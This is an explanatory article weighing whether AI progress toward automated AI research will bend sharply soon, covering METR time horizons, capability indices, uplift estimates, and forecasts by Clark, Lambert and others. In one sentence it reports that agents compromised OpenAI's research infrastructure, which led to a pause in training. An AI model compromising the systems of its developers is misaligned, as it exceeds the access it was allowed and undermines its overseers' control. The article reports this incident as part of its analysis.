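# Whether AI progress toward human-level research ability will bend sharply soon, and how forecasters and policymakers weigh the uncertainty

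## What a sharp bend would be and how AI progress is measured

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable by devising training methods, writing the software that carries them out, testing ideas on small models and then training large ones. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. If they came to do most of it, AI companies could produce better systems sooner, and those systems could speed up research again, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. Some forecasters expect this loop to accelerate progress sharply within a few years. Others expect progress to stay fast but steady, and still others expect it to stall because good research ideas, computing power or money run short.

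A bend is a lasting change in the rate of AI progress, upward or downward, so a single unusually strong or disappointing model does not count as one. Forecasters and policymakers need to judge whether an upward bend is already under way, whether it will continue, and when governments and companies should respond.

### Four shapes of growth

Much forecasting of AI consists of plotting past measurements and extending the line, so the shape of the line matters a great deal. Suppose that some measure of capability starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months. After $t$ months it stands at

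$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{t}{d}.$$

The second equation describes a straight line with slope $1/d$. A logarithmic chart shows equal multiples as equal heights, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 hours to 16, and steady exponential growth looks straight. On an ordinary chart, the same data curve upward ever more steeply, but this is not evidence of a bend because the doubling time has not changed.

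A worked example shows how much the shape matters. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, rates them by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. For successors of a model with a 16-hour horizon to reach a work-month, about 167 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 10.4. That is about 3.4 doublings, since $\log_2 10.4 \approx 3.4$. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision of the measure, gives a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025. METR's original set of tasks gave 109 days, or 3.6 months, for models since 2024. Reaching a work-month would take 24 months at the first pace and 12 at the second. The table adds two hypothetical cases in which the doubling time keeps changing.

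| Shape | On a logarithmic chart | Assumption from 16 hours onward | Months to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | Straight line | Every doubling takes 7 months | 24 |
| One-time change | Straight line, then a steeper straight line | Doubling time drops once, to 3.6 months | 12 |
| Rate that keeps rising | Curve that keeps steepening | First doubling takes 7 months, each later one 20% less than the last | 18 |
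| Slowdown | Curve that flattens | First doubling takes 7 months, each later one 20% more than the last | 30 |

The one-time change reaches the work-month first, but the growth with a rising rate soon overtakes it. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings would take $7/(1-0.8) = 35$ months, so the curve mathematically reaches infinity at that date. In reality some limit would have to intervene, but a forecaster who believes in this shape will expect enormous change within a few years.

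It is hard to tell the shapes apart from a few years of data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in the field, fitted eight kinds of curve to past measurements, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some point, scored it on how well it predicted what came next, then moved the point forward and repeated the test. Several of the faster-than-linear curves did well on most of their measures, so the researchers could tell that progress had sped up, but not at what rate it was growing. They also had to distinguish a bend, which is a change of slope, from a jump, in which a new technique lifts every later model by a fixed amount without changing the pace of improvement.

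### Time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon as a way to express what models can do in units that people understand. To calculate it, METR assembles a set of tasks, 228 of them in the January 2026 version, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed (a geometric mean, which damps the effect of very slow attempts). It then runs each model on each task six times and fits a curve for the chance of success $p$ on a task that takes a human time $t$:

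$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

A stronger model has a higher $\alpha$, while $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $p = 1/2$ the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

The horizon measures task difficulty. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for 16 hours, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

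The weakest part of the measure is the human times for long tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, the estimates for the best models are very imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

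Errors of this kind distort the trend less than the individual readings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks is a bigger concern. When METR revised its task set, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In the example above, that would mean reaching a work-month horizon in 10 months instead of 12.

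The scale itself may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time a task takes a person is only weakly related to how hard it is for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models could appear to speed up as they cross the easier range, even if their underlying ability was growing at its usual pace.

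METR openly acknowledges the limits of its time horizon measure. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people it times have no prior knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so a "two-hour" task is one that takes such a person two hours. Most jobs involve other people, unstated background and results that no program can score, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, extends the method with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*.

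### The capabilities index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and most benchmarks have a short useful life: early models score near zero, and within a few years the best models score near 100%. A capabilities index joins many of them into one long scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which borrows a technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the formula for the score that a model $m$ should get on a benchmark $b$:

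$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but scores rise more steeply on ARC-AGI, so a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of known scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

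The scores have no meaning outside the scale. A model at 150 is not 15% better than a model at 130, and no number of points corresponds to an hour of human work. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the tradeoff for combining so many benchmarks. Forecasters can still look for a change in slope. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that the leading score rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and by 6 for other models. Ho and colleagues (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025) designed the method partly to detect such changes. But their test looked for a single breakpoint, and Epoch AI cautioned in a post of the same name that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

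The index also gives little weight to abilities that its benchmarks neglect. If most of them test code and mathematics, a model can score higher without getting better at anything else. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps an internal version called the AECI. A statistical consultant's post, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, describes it as the same method with the company's own benchmarks added. Because of those extra benchmarks, AECI and ECI scores can't be compared directly.

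### Pretraining loss and compute

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, among other things. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training models to predict. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by how well the models predict text.

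Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of $-\ln p$ over the pieces of the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. OpenAI's published series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same body of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the series with two straight segments, the second about seven times steeper than the first. This steepening is the one-time change in the table above.

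Loss has no ceiling like the 100% limit on benchmark scores, and it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks. But it does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which account for much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it, so losses measured on different companies' private code cannot be compared.

Developers lower the loss by using more training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, or by finding algorithms that get more from each calculation. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company that uses four times the training compute with algorithms three times as efficient has increased its effective compute twelvefold. Some forecasters extend the trend in effective compute to the point where they think AI could do AI research.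 Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that any estimate of that point is a guess, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to match the best researchers.

Experiment compute, the computing power that a laboratory uses to test research ideas, is a separate budget. It matters because an AI system that writes experiments in minutes still has to wait for them to run.

### Uplift, engineering and judgment

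The previous three measures describe models. Uplift describes their effect on research, as the factor by which AI tools speed up a researcher's work. It can be estimated by randomly assigning people's tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the times, or by asking people how much AI speeds them up. METR has also tried using transcripts of coding sessions to estimate the time saved, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. Outsiders have trouble checking the most important figures because companies hold the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

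A large uplift on one kind of task can mean a small uplift overall. If AI makes a share $s$ of a person's work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI asked eight researchers about example tasks. One thought that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate work that takes up 60% of their time. That researcher would work 2.2 times as fast if the AI did this work ten times faster, and still only 2.5 times as fast if it did the work instantly. Another researcher expected the same AI to save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

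The remaining 40% points to a distinction that recurs throughout the dispute, between engineering and research judgment. Engineering is writing code, fixing it and running experiments, while research judgment is choosing worthwhile problems, designing informative experiments and interpreting their results. Owen's researchers described forming hypotheses as quick and engineering as slow, and regarded both as crucial. Interpreting results can be subtle, too. One researcher imagined an AI agent that tries out a new model design and reports failure, which could mean that the design is bad or that the agent made a mistake.

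Reinforcement learning suits engineering because many engineering tasks are verifiable, meaning that a computer can quickly check whether they succeeded, for example by running tests on code. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Choosing a research direction is one such task. So AI could become superb at engineering while people still decided what to try, and the formula above would then cap the gain. The cap is not rigid, since faster engineering lets a researcher attempt more. But every attempt uses experiment compute, and a researcher with poor judgment uses it on experiments that teach little. A forecaster who expects AI to acquire good judgment soon has reason to expect a much sharper bend than one who expects only better coding.

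In June 2026 Epoch AI published a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, in six categories, so that observers could follow the two kinds of work separately. "Running" things, for example, includes watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips healthy and keeping the service to users stable. Each task has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, through 3, where AI does large chunks under close direction, to 5, where AI needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI divided tasks that call for judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, especially finely because people disagree about how much of this work AI can do. The ratings are subjective, and the list is based on how people work now. AI systems doing research might not need some of the tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise the main findings, if they have other ways to share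 information.

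## The case that AI research is about to speed itself up

Forecasters who expect a sharp upward bend within a few years rest their case on five premises:

1. AI already does much of the engineering in AI research.
2. Most progress in AI comes from engineering and large numbers of experiments, and rare insights contribute much less.
3. AI's research judgment is improving too.
4. Better models shorten the next round of research.
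5. Nobody has yet observed anything that would stop the loop.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark laid out much of this argument in *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 essay. He estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement would arrive by the end of 2028, meaning an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. He put the chance at 30% for 2027. He called this a reluctant view and said he based it mainly on public information, such as research papers and released products.

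### AI already does much of the engineering

Clark's main evidence is the speed at which AI systems have improved on tests of skills that AI researchers use every day.

| Test | Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems in software projects | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
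| MLE-Bench | Compete offline in 75 machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training-speed test | Make the training code for a small language model run faster | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |

A human researcher would need 4 to 8 hours to make that training code four times as fast. Clark also points out that many research tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours, which is within the time horizons of 2026 models.

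Clark grants that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them. This works for flaws that differ from test to test. But all these tests consist of verifiable tasks, which AI learns most easily, and the trend doesn't correct for that shared flaw. Clark himself makes this point about kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on chips.

Figures from inside the companies are closer to the real work. Anthropic published its own in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reported that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people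 only supervise. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out about 15,000 tasks drawn from Anthropic's internal records, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so the figures depend on how well Claude judges its own role.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. The agents' total was below the human total until June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

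The premise would be wrong if researchers spent about as long checking and repairing the agents' work as they once spent doing it themselves. Surveying researchers is a poor way to test this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately. Counting code can also mislead. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that a large rise in code output need not bring an equal rise in research when other work is the bottleneck. A better test would give some teams current AI and others none, then compare how much finished research each produced.

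### Most progress comes from engineering and many experiments

Clark compares AI research mostly to building with Lego rather than to discovering general relativity. In his account, researchers take a working system, enlarge part of it, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. They also run many variations of existing experiments, and AI can choose some of those variations. He names two more radical ideas: the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each piece of text). He doesn't think AI can yet produce ideas as radical as these, but he thinks even fairly uncreative systems could keep improving themselves, though more slowly.

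In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches the same view by comparing AI research with mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a proof that settles an isolated question may matter little to them. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, and deep learning has needed little new theory in the past fifteen years. Trying huge numbers of well-defined ideas, which AI already does well, should therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

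On this view, patient search could have found even the transformer. Patel relays an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that someone could have invented it two years before its publication in 2017, because many researchers had already seen the uses of attention, its central mechanism. But the right ingredients are much easier to pick out once the result is known. In 2015, a search would have had to find attention among many other promising ideas, each of which would have taken computing power to test.

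The history of the field could provide evidence against this premise. If most of the gains in training efficiency came from a few ideas that systematic search probably wouldn't have found, automating the routine work would leave the most important part to people. The same would follow if companies ran many times more experiments and efficiency improved no faster.

### AI's research judgment is improving too

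Clark is least sure here. In one of his examples, a group of mathematicians used a Gemini model to attempt about 700 of the problems left by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and considered one mathematically interesting. Clark also saw weak evidence against AI creativity in the fact that nothing more impressive had followed Move 37, the surprising move AlphaGo made in a 2016 match of the board game Go.

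Two other results concern AI research itself. In an Anthropic experiment, a researcher gave a team of agents a general direction on a safety problem, and the agents found methods that beat the company's own baseline. The experiment was small, and the result did not carry over to a production model. PostTrainBench tests whether agents can turn a small, unrefined language model into a useful one. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the developers' own versions of the models. Clark considered even half the human score meaningful because those developers are among the best in the field.

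AI has since become much better at mathematics. Patel recounts that by November it had solved, in 88 hours, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good reason to think AI can achieve a great deal without that kind of judgment, but it does not show that the judgment is improving.

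OpenAI's usage data weakly support Ord's remark. High-level planning was a very small fraction of what its agents wrote between January and August, but a decision that redirects a project may take only a sentence to write.

The premise would fail if newer AI models picked experiments no better than older ones did, judged by how the results held up at full scale and in real use. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), models this judgment as two skills. One is predicting which small experiments will still work at large scale, which researchers can check by running them. The other is telling whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which takes much longer to find out. If both skills improve quickly, AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything by June 2027 in this model. If the second improves at a sixth of that speed, the bend still occurs, but the date slips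 20 months to February 2029.

Others give judgment more weight. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, half of Clark's figure. It also predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will handle software tasks that would take people years, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs little originality. Clark says that if full automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods lack something fundamental that people will have to invent.

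### Better models shorten the next round

Researchers can use each new model in their next round of work, even before its public release. AI shortens the time they spend coding, and it can also write more efficient training code, so the same chips can run more experiments.

OpenAI's data show the first part of this happening. In August 2026 each active experimenter ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although available computing power had also grown significantly. Researchers also needed less help from colleagues. Attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

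*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, considers the possibility that better software alone could keep such a loop going. This would answer the common objection that AI cannot build better chips fast enough. But large training runs still take time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also from Forethought, calculates that progress can race towards infinity only if the time each round of improvement takes falls rapidly towards zero. Even if it doesn't, progress could still be faster than exponential.

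Comparing successive models could show that the premise is wrong. Suppose AI did more of the research for each new generation while computing power grew at its usual rate. If each generation still took as long to develop and brought no larger an improvement, then better models would not be shortening the work that limits how fast AI improves.

### Nobody has observed anything that would stop the loop

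According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where a lack of judgment would be hard to see. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

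The acceleration could also create a bottleneck later. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limits on progress, and says computing power may matter more as other obstacles shrink. One sign of a computing bottleneck would be a growing queue of promising experiments. If agents proposed far more of them than a company's chips could run, and its models improved no faster, a shortage of computing power would have stopped AI research from speeding itself up.

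Companies or governments could also stop it deliberately. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for this class of model fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. Restricting one model may therefore redirect research more than slow it.

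### What the laboratories are aiming for

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI research intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had met the first deadline. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

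OpenAI's 2028 target is less ambitious than Clark's milestone, because OpenAI describes a researcher working under human supervision, while Clark forecasts research with no human involvement. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that its reasons for automating research do not necessarily make a rapid version desirable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready.

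Clark counts such goals as evidence, along with the money behind them. Google DeepMind, which he considers the most cautious of the three leading laboratories, says that AI safety research should be automated "when feasible". Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up, had just raised $500 million to automate AI research. This spending makes some progress likely, but investors have paid for many things that turned out to be impossible or took much longer than they hoped. OpenAI's first deadline is somewhat better evidence because the company announced it a year ahead, though OpenAI also defined success and measured the result.

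### The one-year extrapolation

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz concluded that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it implied "extreme superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version.

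The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes the reasoning. About a year's worth of AI progress took Anthropic from a modest acceleration to a doubled pace. At the doubled pace, another year's worth takes six months. If this doubles the pace again, the next year's worth takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on:

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = \frac{6}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}} = 12 \text{ months}.$$

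Cotra expects this curve to stop short of infinity because there is a limit to how efficient software can be, but thinks the limit is very far away.

The calculation is naive in two ways. It takes METR's estimate at face value, although Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It also assumes that the acceleration is smooth, so that each further year's worth of progress doubles the pace again. The result depends heavily on this second assumption. If each doubling needed twice as much progress as the last, every doubling would take six months, and after a year the pace would be eight times the original, which would still be an enormous bend. A more realistic calculation could also bring the date forward. Cotra's version holds the pace constant between doublings, and letting it rise continuously would cut the twelve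 months to about nine.

Mowshowitz also cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation ratings and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This second estimate is useful because it does not start from METR's figure, but it depends on the ratings that Claude assigned and covers a period when they rose unusually fast.

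Some people who find METR's evidence alarming do not treat the one-year date as the most likely outcome. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where they expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, whom Häggström also quotes, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three and thinks it more likely than not within three years.

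## The case that no sharp bend is near

Most people who doubt that AI research is about to speed itself up still expect AI to keep improving. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to take over much of the engineering. But he thinks better models become harder to build about as fast as AI makes the work easier, so progress stays fast but doesn't accelerate. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argue that AI has become good at research tasks whose results a computer can check, but still can't do open-ended research, where nobody knows at the outset what a good answer looks like.

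### Complexity as a brake

Lambert made his fullest argument in March 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. For a loop of self-improvement to run away, models must keep improving their successors, each improvement must be larger than the last, and the loop must not lose efficiency. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to building new models, but he thinks each round wastes part of the gain, and that the waste grows as companies add more agents and computing power.

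The underlying idea comes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder the next advance becomes. He called this the complexity brake. Lambert applies it to language models in *Thoughts on The Curve*, written for Interconnects after an October 2025 conference. A leading model was once little more than its weights, the numbers that training produces, but it now also needs tools, elaborate systems to serve it to users and products built around it. At the conference, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had summed up Lambert's position as the view that better engineering tools would roughly cancel out the growing difficulty of scaling up computing power. Lambert thought this summary left out complexity, which he expects to slow progress further, on top of the cost of computing power.

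A small calculation makes the argument more precise. Suppose each generation of models takes $r$ times as much research work as the one before, while AI makes researchers $g$ times as productive. If one generation takes $T$ months to develop, the next takes

$$T \cdot \frac{r}{g}.$$

If both numbers are 1.5, every generation takes as long as the last, even though researchers become 50% more productive each time. If $r$ is only 1.3 with the same productivity gains, and the first generation takes 12 months, the fifth takes less than 7, so progress bends upward. Lambert's argument therefore depends on the two numbers nearly matching, and he estimates neither. He has good reasons to think that $r$ is well above 1, but they show only that a steady pace is possible under heavy automation, not that it is likely.

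Lambert's more detailed reasons are about $g$. With autoresearch, a tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, AI agents can already try out changes to a small model until its loss falls. But users don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together instead of improving one number. Lambert's example is PostTrainBench, the test in which agents try to turn an unrefined model into a useful one. In his experience, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. He also recalls that people were excited during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about software that searched automatically for better network designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

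Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running many agents, because copies of the same model tend to propose similar solutions and someone has to direct them. He writes that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Models could direct other models, but Lambert expects them to run into the same limit. He gives little reason why a model with good judgment would run out of ideas as quickly as a person. He also expects organisations to slow progress slightly, because people will go on deciding who gets computing power, and companies are unlikely to let AI systems experiment unsupervised with billions of dollars' worth of it.

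Lambert nevertheless predicted that 2026 would "feel like a huge step." He compares it with 2023, when developers scaled up to GPT-4, and with the arrival of reasoning models, each of which set off a burst of progress that later slowed. In his view, AI companies are now getting a one-time gain from using AI to refine their whole way of working, which would make 2026 a jump rather than the start of a bend.

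### How far Lambert has moved

By September 2026 many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had become much more worried about the pace of progress. Lambert, in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), kept all three of his frictions and attributed much of the alarm to the culture of San Francisco's AI companies, which he thinks amplifies every concern. But he was less sure than in October 2025, when he had been confident that no runaway acceleration was coming, and he now thought it possible that the companies had seen frightening breakthroughs they had not made public. He wrote that foundational discoveries by AI that took imagination would change his mind, but that thousands of agents working on measurable problems would not, because those gains are fairly predictable and companies can buy them with more computing power.

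Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team and expects somewhat faster progress than Lambert does, also found the published evidence unconvincing. In an interview that month, Lambert's *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), Denain said the most striking figure was that spending on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own researchers was doubling every month. Some of the increase might only reflect a switch from ChatGPT, and Denain did not take it as strong evidence of runaway progress within six months. The interview took place several weeks before METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before.

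Lambert made a larger concession in October, when he called it reasonable to predict, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), that AI would automate pretraining research within two to three years, or at least the choice of data and network design for today's kind of model. A year earlier he had expected even research engineering, which means implementing someone else's idea and comparing it with existing methods, to take three to seven years to automate. He had not expected AI to replace researchers fully within five to ten years. The two forecasts can both be right, since he still expects people to come up with new kinds of models, but he now leaves considerably less of the research to people than he did a year earlier.

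He also expects the cost of a given level of AI to fall almost exponentially, possibly faster than it has so far. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that progress will look "more linear than exponential", because he doesn't say how he is measuring progress. Models' scores on Epoch AI's index could rise by the same number of points every year while their time horizons doubled every few months, so progress would look linear on one measure and exponential on the other. Until Lambert picks a measure, almost any outcome short of a runaway could be described either way.

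### Research that is hard to check

Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their position in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, and reject the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species. Their position never depended on AI being weak. When GPT-5 disappointed many people, they warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this was a poor reason to adopt their view. Self-improvement is the main development that could undermine it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" AI progress takes some sudden turn, and gave self-improvement as his example.

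Skeptics of an early bend begin by arguing that reinforcement learning improves models fastest on verifiable tasks. Choosing a research direction is not one of these tasks, since the experiments may take months and a good choice may only look good years later. Benchmarks also favour verifiable tasks, because scoring has to be automatic. A model's scores on AI research benchmarks can therefore rise quickly while its ability to do research improves much more slowly.

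*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summer 2026 post on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, applied this argument to self-improvement. Researchers doing open-ended work have to pursue promising hypotheses, notice when they are on the wrong track and go back to try something unusual. The post describes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents did all the engineering for two research projects but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they were already known for doubting rapid self-improvement, and say they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. The team could not agree on whether the agents lacked creativity or had simply become stuck on their early ideas.

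Some researchers who expect much faster progress see the same difficulty. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel talked to Beren Millidge of Zyphra, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, O'Neill distinguished research with a measurable goal from research that changes the goal. His example of the second kind was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games when Alec Radford, at OpenAI, chose to train a model to predict the next piece of text. O'Neill considered this a leap of intuition that no amount of optimisation would have produced. Millidge added that a self-sustaining loop needs an AI that can repeatedly set a goal, pursue it, judge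 the result and set a new goal without going off course.

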